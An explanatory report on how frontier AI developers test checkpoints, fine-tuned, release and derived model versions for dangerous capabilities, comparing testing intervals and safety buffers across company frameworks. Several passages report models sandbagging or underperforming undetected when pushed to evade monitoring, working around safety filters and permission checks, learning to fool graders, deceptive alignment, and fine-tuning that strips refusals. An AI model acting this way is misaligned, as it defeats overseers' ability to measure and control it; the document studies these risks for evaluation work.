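# Testing fine-tuned and intermediate versions of AI models before release

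## The versions of a model and what it means to test them

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for severe risks before releasing them to the public. They check, for example, whether a model could help a person with modest training make a biological weapon, or help a criminal break into a hospital's network. A model passes through many versions during training and keeps changing after release, so any testing policy has to specify which versions to test.

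The main developers set out their answers in safety frameworks, which are published policies on testing models for severe risks and acting on the results. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind were among the first. In 2023 and 2024 these three promised to test several kinds of intermediate version, but from late 2024 they narrowed or replaced those promises. Judging this change requires knowing how a model is made.

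### From first training to the cheaper copy

Heron is a model invented for this example. In January its maker begins pretraining, the first large-scale training on text. Heron repeatedly predicts the next word in an enormous body of writing, and the training program slightly adjusts Heron's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it does, so that later predictions are better. The run lasts three months. Every few hours the company saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint (Anthropic's word is "snapshot"), partly so that a hardware failure will not force it to start over. The later checkpoints contain a good deal of knowledge about chemistry, medicine and computer code, but they only continue a text, so Heron may respond to a question with an answer or with five more questions.

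Post-training, which means all the training after that, starts in April. Part of it is fine-tuning, further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples or tasks: here, some thousands of good answers to questions. A larger part is reinforcement learning. Heron attempts a task such as repairing a faulty program, an automatic grader scores the attempt, and the training makes the steps that led to high scores more likely. Models that train this way learn to reason at length before answering, to try different strategies and to recognise their own mistakes, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). (A system card is the report a company publishes on the testing of a model it releases.)

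Post-training also teaches Heron to decline harmful requests. The company keeps a separate helpful-only version that does not get this training and carries out requests without refusing. The company does not sell this version, but testers need it because they can't tell from a refusal whether the model could have answered.

By May the company's own engineers are using a checkpoint of Heron to write code. This is called internal deployment, and it often begins well before the public hears of a model. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a post from January 2025, describes three risks that begin at this stage or earlier: an outsider steals the weights, an employee misuses the model, or an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks with little supervision) pursues a goal that nobody gave it. Tests run just before release come too late for all three. OpenAI encrypted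 the checkpoints of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and required the model to pass tests of its behaviour before staff could use it. Outsiders have begun to examine this stage too. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

In June the company picks a release candidate, the version it intends to release unless tests reveal a problem. After finding a fault, it trains the model a little more and picks another candidate. On 10 July it releases Heron. The release version consists of the weights, the standing instructions that precede each conversation, the tools Heron can call, the filters that screen requests, and the limit on how long it may reason. The same weights can therefore be used in two products. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos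 5.1 covers a single model released under two names. Fable is for the general public, and Mythos, which has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, is for vetted users.

Three months later, Heron gets an update produced by a few more weeks of reinforcement learning. Real intervals can be shorter. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) came out ten weeks after the launch of version 5.1. Outsiders learn little about what happens between versions. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful difference between the training summary in the new system card and earlier ones.

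The company also sells Heron Mini, which costs a tenth as much to run. The company's engineers made it by distillation, in which a small model is trained to imitate a large one's answers, and then compressed it by storing each weight with fewer digits. The October update and Heron Mini are both derived versions, meaning models made from an earlier one. Some business customers also pay to fine-tune Heron on their own documents, creating versions that the company's testers never see.

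### What a test result belongs to

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm. The company compares the result with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which its policy requires stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for instance, a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what tools available in 2021 could give. Testers can't have novices build weapons, so they use proxies: automated tests with scores fixed in advance as warning signs, and slower exercises in which human experts work with the model and judge how much it helped.

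Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks. Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable, but reaching a verdict from such scores takes judgement. Writing about the model's successor, Mowshowitz complains that readers cannot tell what higher score would have crossed the next biological threshold.

The score also depends on elicitation, which is the effort to bring out all that a model can do through prompts, tools or fine-tuning. Write *s*(*v*, *e*) for the score of version *v* under elicitation *e*. The risk from that version depends on the highest score an attacker could reach using any *e* within their resources. Testers try only some of these methods, so, apart from chance, the best score they find cannot exceed that maximum and may be well below it. For this reason, OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real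 use. If the company changes *v*, the old result gives no bound on the new version unless someone can argue that the change was too small to matter.

Even the software that runs a test can change the scores. Anthropic recently updated its copy of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of virology questions with images, to support newer models' settings for reasoning and effort. With the update, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, reversing their order. Anthropic considers the differences too small to be meaningful, which is probably right, but if a company had set its threshold at 0.57, the update would have changed which model exceeded it.

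It can be hard to tell which version of a model a score belongs to. The experts who tested Mythos 5.1 for biological risk generally used an earlier helpful-only snapshot, which Anthropic calls representative of the final model and which still refused occasionally. Several of the automated biology scores also come from that snapshot. But Anthropic's summary of findings, a few pages earlier in the same document, says that "all the evaluations in this section" were run on the final snapshot. OpenAI warns that the scores it publishes at a model's launch come from the version it evaluated then, while those it later publishes for comparison may come from a newer version of the same model.

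### Five promises that sound alike

Someone who asks whether a company "tests its models before release" may have any of five promises in mind.

The promise to test a model at intervals during training guards against dangerous abilities that appear early, while the model is still on the company's servers and the main risks are theft and careless staff. A company that tests only at the end could have a dangerous model for months without knowing it. The interval is usually measured in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. Three times the computation with algorithms twice as efficient gives six times the effective compute. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a review from December 2025, checks whether companies state their testing frequency in effective compute or in fixed periods of time.

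The length of the interval between tests matters because of the safety buffer, the margin between the score that triggers an alarm and the score the company believes is dangerous. Suppose the alarm is set at 60 points, the danger level is 80, and models have never gained more than 15 points between rounds of testing. A Heron checkpoint that scores 59 triggers no alarm, and if the pattern holds, it will score at most 74 in the next round. If the company skips a round, the model could gain 30 points and reach 89 before it is tested again. Longer intervals therefore need wider buffers, and lengthening the interval without widening the buffer weakens the test even if its questions stay the same.

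In worst-case fine-tuning, testers train the model further in one dangerous field to bring out the greatest ability it can reach there. OpenAI's first framework, as quoted by METR, used the phrase "worst known case". A helpful-only version no longer refuses requests, whereas a version given worst-case fine-tuning has also practised in the field being tested. Without this step, a company can conclude that a model is incapable when it only lacks practice.

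A promise to test the release version itself matters because thorough tests take weeks and companies go on training in the meantime. If Heron's testers start on the candidate of 1 June and the company releases the candidate of 3 July, the public gets a model with a month of extra training that nobody has tested. The company could miss a new ability, a safeguard weakened by the extra training, or the effect of a tool, such as a web browser, that it switched on for launch.

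Each update to a model may be too small to justify a new round of tests, but the changes can add up. Six updates that each raise a score by 5 per cent raise it by 34 per cent together. Distilling or compressing a model may weaken its safety training as well as its skills. Heron Mini is probably weaker than Heron, but the company does not know how much of Heron's skill or safety training it has kept until someone tests it.

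The last promise is to allow for what customers or thieves might do by fine-tuning. It covers danger that arises after the model leaves the company's control, and it matters most when the company publishes the weights, because then anyone can retrain them and nobody can recall them. A company that ignores it could correctly find its own model safe and still give others most of what they need to make a dangerous one. Worst-case fine-tuning is one way to keep this promise, and people easily confuse the two. The company can also add a margin to its test scores, decline to sell fine-tuning, or use a safety case (a structured, evidence-based argument that an activity is acceptably safe) to argue that its security makes theft very unlikely.

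A company can keep some of these promises, break others, and still truthfully say that it tested the model before release. Heron's maker might test checkpoints in February, March and May as scheduled, then release a July version without testing it. It would have kept its promise to test at regular intervals but not its promise to test the release version. A rival might test no checkpoints all spring, then spend a month testing the exact model it will sell, with every tool attached. Its customers would get a tested model, but its staff would have worked for months with an untested one.

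A promise to test fine-tuned versions can partly substitute for a promise to test later checkpoints. If the April checkpoint stays far below the danger level even after worst-case fine-tuning in biology, ordinary post-training in May and June is unlikely to raise it above that level, because the testers have already tried harder to increase the model's dangerous capabilities. This inference fails if the company's reinforcement learning is much more effective than the testers' fine-tuning, and experiments are needed to determine how often that happens.

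### Ability and behaviour

Everything so far concerns what a model can do. When testing for ability, the tester tries as hard as possible to get the model to succeed, and one success in many attempts may be enough to cause worry. Other tests measure what the model tends to do without such pressure. The tester gives it ordinary work and counts how often something goes wrong, without intervening. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, its coding tool, and found that GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for more serious misconduct as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tracked Mythos 5.1 during internal use and found it working around safety filters or permission checks in less than 0.01 per cent of monitored responses.

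The two can change independently. Astra behaved better than its predecessor in that simulation, but it was also the first OpenAI model to reach "Critical", the higher of the framework's two levels, in cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 did better than Claude Opus 5 on almost every cybersecurity test that Anthropic reported, but slightly worse on a broad automated check for misconduct.

A model's abilities and behaviour can also change at different times. Heron picks up most of its biology in pretraining, between January and March. When the company teaches it to refuse in May, its behaviour changes sharply but its knowledge doesn't, which is why the helpful-only version is useful. A batch of badly graded coding tasks in June could teach Heron to fool the grader without making it a much better programmer. Tests of biological ability in April would miss this habit, and tests of behaviour in May might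 too. Some kinds of misbehaviour may be detectable only during training. METR gives the example of deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others.

The right version to test depends on whether the tester is measuring the model's ability or its behaviour. Ability is best measured on the helpful-only version, or one with worst-case fine-tuning. Those versions are useless for testing behaviour because the developer has removed the habits being tested, so the tester needs the release version with its real instructions and tools. For example, when Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on its public website, the safety instructions there improved the model's handling of harmful requests.

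The result of an ability test can depend on how a model is inclined to behave, because the model might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Its score would then understate what it can do. OpenAI defines sandbagging as a matter of both "ability and propensity". In tests that pushed Astra to evade monitoring, OpenAI found that it could underperform on purpose without detection. A low score from such a model is good evidence of low ability only if the model is not inclined to underperform unprompted.

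## The first promises, 2023 to 2024

The leading companies' first public promises were about what their models could do, and they tied testing to release. On 21 July 2023 seven American companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, accepted voluntary commitments brokered by the Biden administration. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they agreed to red-team their models, which means having people attack a model on purpose to find out what harm it can do. They agreed to look at help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, at hacking, at the use of tools and physical machines, and at whether a model could copy itself. The commitment applied to "all major public releases of new models within scope".

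The first promises covered only models more powerful overall than anything then on the market, and the White House gave GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 as examples of models they had to surpass. For a second round that September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) replaced this standard with each company's own most advanced model. The next flagship from a company that trailed the leaders was now covered even if it was less powerful than GPT-4. Neither wording covered a derived version weaker than its parent, such as Heron Mini, the cheap copy of the invented model Heron.

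The testing promise did not cover checkpoints either. The companies promised to guard the weights of unreleased models against hackers and disloyal staff, so they evidently accepted that an unreleased model could be worth stealing. But they did not promise to test those models to find out which would be dangerous if stolen. The list also did not name anyone to audit the companies, as *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (AP, 2023) pointed out the same day.

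### Anthropic's two clocks

Two months later, Anthropic (2023) went much further in version 1.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 19 September. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASL), loosely modelled on biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It placed Claude 2, then Anthropic's newest model, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or passed half of a set of tasks that test for early signs of self-replication. Anthropic promised to pause training before a model's abilities outgrew its security.

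To know when to pause, Anthropic had to test models while they were still in training. It would test after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even in the middle of a run, and also every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

Heron's year shows why scheduling tests by effective compute alone would not have been enough. Most of the growth in its computation ends with pretraining in March. Anthropic gave a model's errors in predicting unseen text as an example of how to track effective compute. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks from April to June could make Heron a far better programmer without making it any better at predicting text. Its effective compute, measured by those errors, would then not rise even as the model became more dangerous, and only the time-based rule would require a test.

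Anthropic said a model belonged at ASL-3 if it was dangerous at any stage of its training, or if someone could make it dangerous with extra work costing less than 1 per cent of the total training cost. The second condition was there because a model might be stolen. A thief could almost certainly remove a model's training to refuse harmful requests within that budget, so Anthropic considered such training probably irrelevant to the model's level. Of the promises described earlier, only this one allowed for fine-tuning by customers or thieves, and no other early framework put a number on how much to allow for. Anthropic also said that if it sold a fine-tuning service for ASL-3 models, its red team would have to attack them through that service too. It warned that a model might never pass if customers could fine-tune it without supervision or download its weights.

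Anthropic acknowledged several difficulties: models come in discrete sizes, testing them in mid-training takes effort, and serious tests probably require fine-tuning and a lot of time. A half-trained model may also do badly because it has not gone through the slow later stages of fine-tuning. Anthropic committed to some fine-tuning of such models before testing them, and relied on a safety buffer to cover the difference between that and full fine-tuning. It said it might adopt full fine-tuning in mid-training at higher safety levels. It also allowed itself to start with a simple test, such as a set of multiple-choice questions, and to run more demanding tests only if the model did well.

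The policy set out what Anthropic would do when a test raised an alarm. If security measures for the next level were ready, the company would put them in place and continue training. If they weren't, it would stop training and check whether the alarm was genuine. After a false alarm, it would write new tests and amend the policy before resuming, and after a genuine one it would wait until the measures were in place. If the model had already passed the danger level, the company would lock down the weights at once, and senior staff, including the chief executive, would consider deleting them. If testers had underestimated a released model, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and look for serious risks among existing customers.

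### OpenAI's beta, read closely

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* on 18 December 2023. Under the framework, OpenAI would grade each model as low, medium, high or critical in four fields: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and autonomy. It would grade the model in each field both with and without safety measures. OpenAI could release a model only if its grades with safety measures were medium or lower, and could develop it further only if those grades were high or lower.

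OpenAI wanted the first grade to reflect the "worst known case", so it promised to test base models, which have had only pretraining, using the best prompts its staff could write. It would also test fine-tuned versions without safeguards, each "designed for the particular misuse vector". This is worst-case fine-tuning, with one version for hacking, another for biological weapons and so on. OpenAI would run these tests "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change", before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute had more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough.

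A separate sentence, in the chapter on governance, mentions checkpoints: "we will perform periodic evaluations (e.g., of checkpoints) during model training". This is weak on its own because it gives no interval and includes checkpoints only as an example. Someone could read it to mean that OpenAI had promised only occasional, light tests of checkpoints and planned to test fine-tuned versions only of the finished model.

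That reading fits poorly with the rest of the text, because the tests OpenAI promised to run during training are the same ones it promised to run on the fine-tuned versions. In its web summary, which Mowshowitz quotes in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises even more plainly to test all its frontier models, "including at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs". The natural meaning is that at each doubling OpenAI would take a checkpoint, fine-tune copies of it for each kind of harm, and test the copies. Anthropic had promised half as many rounds, with lighter fine-tuning during training.

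OpenAI did not define effective compute, so an outsider could not have worked out when it had doubled. It also gave no figure for a safety buffer, although it did promise to act on forecasts. In one of its example scenarios, staff discover a much better way of prompting and project that a model still in training will reach "critical" in cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI halts work on that model until it has safety measures in place, then tests both the worst-case version and the protected version every month.

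OpenAI also used the word "deployment" more narrowly than Anthropic did. For OpenAI, it meant releasing a technology outside the company, so its rule against deploying models graded above medium did not apply to use by its own staff. Anthropic's deployment measures for ASL-3 also covered internal use.

Mowshowitz also objected to OpenAI's plan to decide whether to continue training based on the second grade, the one given after safety measures. He argued that these measures can't be relied on unless they are in place continuously, because a model that reaches the critical level at any point in training is already a danger to the people training it. A pretraining checkpoint has not yet learned to refuse anything, so its second grade could only be good because of measures outside the model, such as isolating it.

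### Google DeepMind's aim and the Seoul pledge

*Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced Google DeepMind's policy on 17 May 2024. The *Frontier Safety Framework* itself has seven "Critical Capability Levels", its term for capability thresholds, in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. The company was "aiming to" test its models "every 6x in effective compute and for every 3 months of fine-tuning ...". It roughly estimated that a sixfold rise in effective compute corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large.

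The second interval, "three months of fine-tuning progress", is ambiguous. It could mean three calendar months or the amount of improvement that three months of fine-tuning normally brings. A company that doubled the size of its fine-tuning team could make that much improvement in less than three months. Anthropic's rule avoids this ambiguity because it calls for a test every three months.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework stated its testing intervals as an aim. *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious* correctly objected that an aim is not a commitment, but other readers missed the distinction. Albergotti (2024), in *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*, wrote that the models "will be reevaluated" whenever the computing power used to train them rises sixfold, and *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework* summarised the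 intervals as a minimum. Google DeepMind had given itself until early 2025 to put the framework into practice, and it introduced version 2.0 on 4 February 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025), so the first version cannot have been in full force for long.

Google DeepMind took a broader view of derived versions than OpenAI did. It treated a model's capabilities as including anything that "reasonably foreseeable" fine-tuning and scaffolding could add. Scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. Google DeepMind also wrote that its safeguards might apply to models "and their descendants", but it set no schedule for testing the descendants.

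Four days after this announcement, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate, before and during training". The words "as appropriate" let each company decide whether to test checkpoints at all. The commitments do not set an interval between tests or mention fine-tuned versions.

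The signatories promised more about how they would act on test results than about the testing itself. They would define the level at which a risk becomes intolerable and, in extreme cases, would not develop or deploy a model whose risk they could not keep below that level. A company can hardly keep a promise to stop developing a model unless it tests the model during development, so this commitment depended on the weaker one about testing. The companies also agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in France. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had theirs. By March 2025, METR counted four more signatories to the pledge.

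### How an interval and a buffer work together

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both measured the safety buffer and the interval between tests in effective compute, so readers can easily check whether the buffer covers the interval.

Anthropic aimed for a sixfold buffer, meaning that its tests should trigger a warning when a model had one sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. If a model would become dangerous at 600 units, for example, the warning threshold would be 100. A checkpoint tested at 99 units would trigger no warning, and training would continue. The next test would come after a fourfold increase, at 396 units. That test would trigger the warning, and effective compute would have to increase by another factor of about 1.5 before the model became dangerous.

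If the buffer is *b* and the interval is *k*, a model that narrowly avoids the alarm at one test will have reached *k*/*b* of the danger level by the next, which leaves a margin of *b*/*k*. A run whose effective compute grows *G*-fold has log *G* / log *k* steps. The table applies both formulas to the three frameworks, for a run that grows 100-fold.

| Framework | Interval in effective compute | Steps in a 100-fold run | Stated buffer | Margin in the worst case |
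|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | 2-fold | 6.6 | none | cannot be calculated |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4-fold | 3.3 | 6-fold | 1.5-fold |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6-fold | 2.6 | 6-fold | none |

Google DeepMind planned to design tests that it was confident would raise an alarm before a model came within a sixfold rise, or within three months of fine-tuning, of a critical level. This buffer is the same size as the interval between its tests, which leaves no margin. A model that only just avoided the alarm could reach the critical level just as the next test was due. With the same sixfold buffer, OpenAI's interval would have left a threefold margin. The "or" in Google DeepMind's plan is also a weakness, because a model can go through both a sixfold rise and three months of fine-tuning between tests, and a buffer sized for one does not cover both.

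Anthropic's buffer was larger than the interval between tests by a factor of 1.5. The company said it made the buffer larger so that training could continue safely during testing. But this margin also had to allow for the lighter fine-tuning of half-trained models and for any new fine-tuning or prompting methods invented between tests.

Suppose proper fine-tuning would have improved the checkpoint as much as doubling its effective compute, and the testers missed this. The checkpoint they measured at 99 units was really equivalent to 198. By the next test, the model would be equivalent to 792, well past the danger level of 600. Any missed gain worth more than a factor of 1.5 would put the model past that level by the next test, even if the testers kept exactly to their schedule. Experiments are needed to determine whether fine-tuning can add that much.

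Intervals set by effective compute are uneven in time. Suppose Heron's successor trains for 100 days at a steady pace and finishes with 100 times Heron's effective compute. It matches Heron after one day. The doublings then fall on days 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, the fourfold steps on days 4, 16 and 64, and the sixfold steps on days 6 and 36. The tests are closest together at the start, when compute is growing fastest in proportion to the amount already used. After day 64, neither OpenAI's rule nor Anthropic's requires another test based on compute before the run ends, although more than a third of the training remains.

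The margin also limits how long testing can take. If the new model falls just short of triggering Anthropic's alarm on day 4, it will reach the danger level around day 24. The next test starts on day 16, so the testers have about eight days to deliver a result, or the company has to stop training while it waits. If the model instead falls just short on day 16, the next test starts on day 64 and the model reaches the danger level around day 96, which gives the testers about 32 days.

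All of this assumes that ability rises smoothly with effective compute, but Anthropic itself warned that performance may not scale linearly with compute in the middle of a training run.

### Can an ability appear between two tests?

SaferAI, which assesses how AI companies manage risk, sent OpenAI a commentary that called the twofold interval a "substantial and welcome improvement" on Anthropic's fourfold one. According to earlier research that SaferAI cited, in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a new task from examples in the prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. SaferAI concluded that some other ability could change the risk within a threefold increase or less, and that Anthropic's approach was therefore potentially unsafe.

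A fivefold rise in compute contains at least two doublings, so under OpenAI's rule at least two tests would take place while the ability was emerging. Anthropic's rule would require at least one, and under Google DeepMind's the whole change could happen between two tests. SaferAI's further step from fivefold to threefold is a conjecture. In-context learning is also only one ability, and a useful one, so skill with viruses or software exploits may not arrive as suddenly. Still, a buffer measured in compute offers little protection against an ability that does arrive suddenly, because the earlier tests would find almost nothing alarming.

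Defenders of these policies relied on progress being continuous. Hubinger (2023), who worked at Anthropic and had helped draft its policy, argued for responsible scaling policies in general in *RSPs are pauses done right*. In the discussion that followed, he recommended running the tests throughout the training of the next model, and he thought progress needed to be only slightly continuous for this to work. A reader asked why Anthropic had chosen a factor of four, and remarked that a model in training with three times the compute of GPT-4 would be well worth examining. Anthropic's policy does not explain how the company chose the number, though the company did write that higher safety levels might call for tests at every doubling.

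Another dispute was about capability gains that come from outside the training run. Hubinger had written that testers can measure capabilities reliably with fine-tuning and careful engineering. The machine-learning researcher David Krueger disagreed strongly in the comments under Hubinger's post. He argued that new ways of drawing out a model's abilities appear often and without warning, and gave the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. In his view, a company's testers are competing with everyone in the world who might find such a method.

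Hubinger conceded that his statement had probably been too strong but thought the problem manageable. He replied that such gains were generally not large, especially compared with those from scaling, and that chain-of-thought did not help much on most tasks. That judgement now looks wrong, since companies train their leading models to reason at length. Even in 2023, the comparison with scaling would not have settled the matter, because a gain can be small compared with the step from one generation of models to the next and still be larger than a factor of 1.5.

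Another commenter on *RSPs are pauses done right* applied the same worry to the 1 per cent rule. The commenter granted that the limit makes the risk easier to measure, but called it far from conservative if the company assumes that someone may steal the model. Thieves can spend more than 1 per cent, and they can wait for better methods. SaferAI expected that within a year of a model's release, people would find better methods than any the model's testers had tried. It therefore asked OpenAI to explain how it would deal with such improvements, and suggested Anthropic's three-month schedule as an example. OpenAI had also promised to test "after training", but had set no fixed date.

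### Was such frequent testing practical?

OpenAI's rule would have required at least 24 fine-tuned versions of Heron's successor in 100 days (six doublings times four fields), as well as tests of the base model at each doubling. Sixteen of those versions would have come from checkpoints saved in the first 16 days. Mowshowitz called testing at every doubling "great" but observed that drawing out a model's full abilities each time is neither fast nor cheap. He doubted that any small team could find everything the public would find after release, and he wanted companies to set lower thresholds to allow for this. SaferAI preferred OpenAI's interval to Anthropic's "if they're able to stick to it". OpenAI replaced the beta in April 2025.

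SaferAI also warned that after a test raised an alarm, a company might go back to the last checkpoint, change the mix of training data, and retrain until the test no longer raised one. Repeating this would favour models that score just below the threshold in every field at once, or models that do worse in tests than in real use. More frequent tests make this easier, because the last checkpoint without an alarm is always recent. SaferAI hoped that companies would learn to predict dangerous abilities from smaller models, so that they could build in safeguards from the start of a run.

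Anthropic's option of starting with a short test reduces the workload more directly. Most early checkpoints of Heron's successor would need only a brief set of questions, and the experts could spend their weeks on the few that scored well. This works only if the short test rarely misses a dangerous model. It is most likely to miss one midway through pretraining, when a checkpoint may have absorbed a good deal of virology but cannot yet answer questions reliably.

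## Experiments on how far fine-tuning changes a model

Under Anthropic's first policy, testers could safely miss a gain in ability only if it was worth no more than a 1.5-fold rise in effective compute. Three months after the policy took effect, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* that most of the gains they examined were worth more than a 5-fold rise.

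### Gains measured in computation

Their unit is the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model is trained with an amount of computation *C*, and an improvement such as fine-tuning or a better prompt then raises its score on a test. If ordinary training alone would have needed *C*′ to reach the higher score, the gain is *C*′/*C*.

Toolformer, for example, is a model with 6.7 billion weights, fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. On tests of factual knowledge, maths and dates, it beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights and took about 20 times as much computation to train, so the gain on those tests was more than 20. On question answering, Toolformer beat a model trained with about 7 times its computation, which shows a gain of only about 7 or more.

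Fine-tuning usually took less than 1 per cent of the computation used to train the original model, so Anthropic's 1 per cent allowance for thieves would have covered most of the methods on the list. The clear exceptions were training on a carefully cleaned set of scientific texts (about 10 per cent) and training a small model on a larger one's explanations (about 2.5 per cent). Davidson and colleagues put the computing cost of GPT-4 at around $50 million. One per cent of that is $500,000, and teaching a model to use a web browser took about 0.01 per cent, or $5,000. Chain-of-thought prompting, the method that Krueger and Hubinger had argued about that autumn, needed no training. On many tests it improved results as much as a more than ninefold increase in training computation would have, though each answer took about ten times as much computation to produce.

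If Anthropic's testers missed a fivefold gain in effective compute, it would nearly exhaust the company's sixfold buffer. The checkpoint that scored as if it had 99 units of effective compute would be equivalent to 495, with the danger level at 600, and by the next test it would be equivalent to 1,980. This is too pessimistic as a forecast, because the testers already used prompts and some fine-tuning, and only the gains they missed count against the buffer. The gains are also often narrow. Training GPT-3 to follow instructions improved its instruction-following as much as a more than 3,900-fold increase in training compute would have, but it brought no improvement on many other language tests.

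Davidson and colleagues worked from figures in other papers and ran no experiments of their own. They had little confidence in any single estimate and left open how much several methods would add when combined. The models they covered had received little post-training, so much of their ability had yet to be drawn out. Companies have since made tool use, long reasoning and instruction-following part of standard post-training, so the methods they listed would probably add much less to a release version today. The methods would still add a great deal to a checkpoint from the middle of pretraining, which has had no post-training, and the promises of 2023 covered such checkpoints.

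### Recovering an ability that a model hides

When a model scores badly, a tester needs to know whether fine-tuning would have revealed more ability. To study this, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, hid an ability in each model themselves, so they knew in advance what was there to find. They trained models with about 7 billion weights to do their best when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Then they tried to recover the hidden ability by fine-tuning, without the password.

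The researchers could easily recover the hidden ability if they had good examples to train on. In tasks with long answers, such as writing a program, a single correct demonstration often recovered most of it. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Demonstrations of one kind of problem also unlocked other kinds, including some that the researchers had locked with a different password. When trained only on poor demonstrations, the model did better than the answers it was copying but stayed below its hidden level, however many it saw. Reinforcement learning could make up most of that difference, provided the researchers could recognise a good answer and the demonstrations were not too poor.

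These results support OpenAI's 2023 promise to fine-tune a version for each kind of harm, since they show that a little fine-tuning can defeat at least one form of sandbagging. But the conditions favored the tester, because the researchers were removing concealment that they had themselves added by fine-tuning. Underperformance that a model learns over months of reinforcement learning may be harder to remove.

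Greenblatt and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable once a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people writing the demonstrations. In hacking, testers can partly avoid this problem by using reinforcement learning, which needs only a program that checks whether an attack worked. Nobody can check a laboratory plan thousands of times a day, so testers in biology depend more on what their experts can demonstrate.

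### OpenAI's own fine-tuned versions

OpenAI published a small result of this kind on 31 January 2025, in the system card for its model o3-mini (OpenAI, 2025). The card describes three tasks that a laboratory assistant might do at a computer: using AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins; finding a virus's genome in a public database; and ordering DNA from a supplier. A version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had fine-tuned succeeded at the AlphaFold task in 10 per cent of its attempts, while the fifteen other combinations of model and software all scored zero. The fine-tuned version failed the other two tasks every time, but o3-mini found the genome in at least 92 per cent of its attempts.

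The 10 per cent score is weak evidence that fine-tuning helped. OpenAI describes ten attempts per task, which would make the score a single success, though the number of attempts probably varied, since some other scores in the same table, such as 92 and 17 per cent, cannot come from ten attempts. A model with a long-run success rate of 10 per cent would still fail ten times in a row about 35 per cent of the time, so some of the others may have been just as good. OpenAI ran ordinary GPT-4o only with a different browsing tool, so the success could have come from the training, the software or luck. OpenAI commented that the fine-tuned model "often gets derailed".

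Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, argued in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that companies underestimate their models' risks unless they test versions trained for particular dangerous tasks. A commenter who had worked on the first such tests in 2022 recalled warning colleagues that the effort would be "worse than useless" if fine-tuning never became an important part of it. Another commenter objected that the most capable version of a model does not exist yet on the day of release, because people keep building better software around it. That is true, and it limits what any test before release can show. But as a reply pointed out, companies sometimes already have specialised versions of a model in house, and they do not seem to test those either.

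The fullest public experiment came in August 2025, when OpenAI was about to publish the weights of its model gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who could not build such a model from scratch but had skilled engineers and at least $1 million of computing time to train it further. Using OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning tools, they trained the model to stop refusing, and then trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. Refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and with a little care the model lost none of its general ability.

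Fine-tuning raised the biology scores substantially. On one set of long written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the expert level of about 20 per cent. The fine-tuned version still did worse than experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that skill. The researchers also compared it with a helpful-only version of o3, an OpenAI model rated below the "High" threshold. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. It did about as well as o3 on average on four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit organisation.

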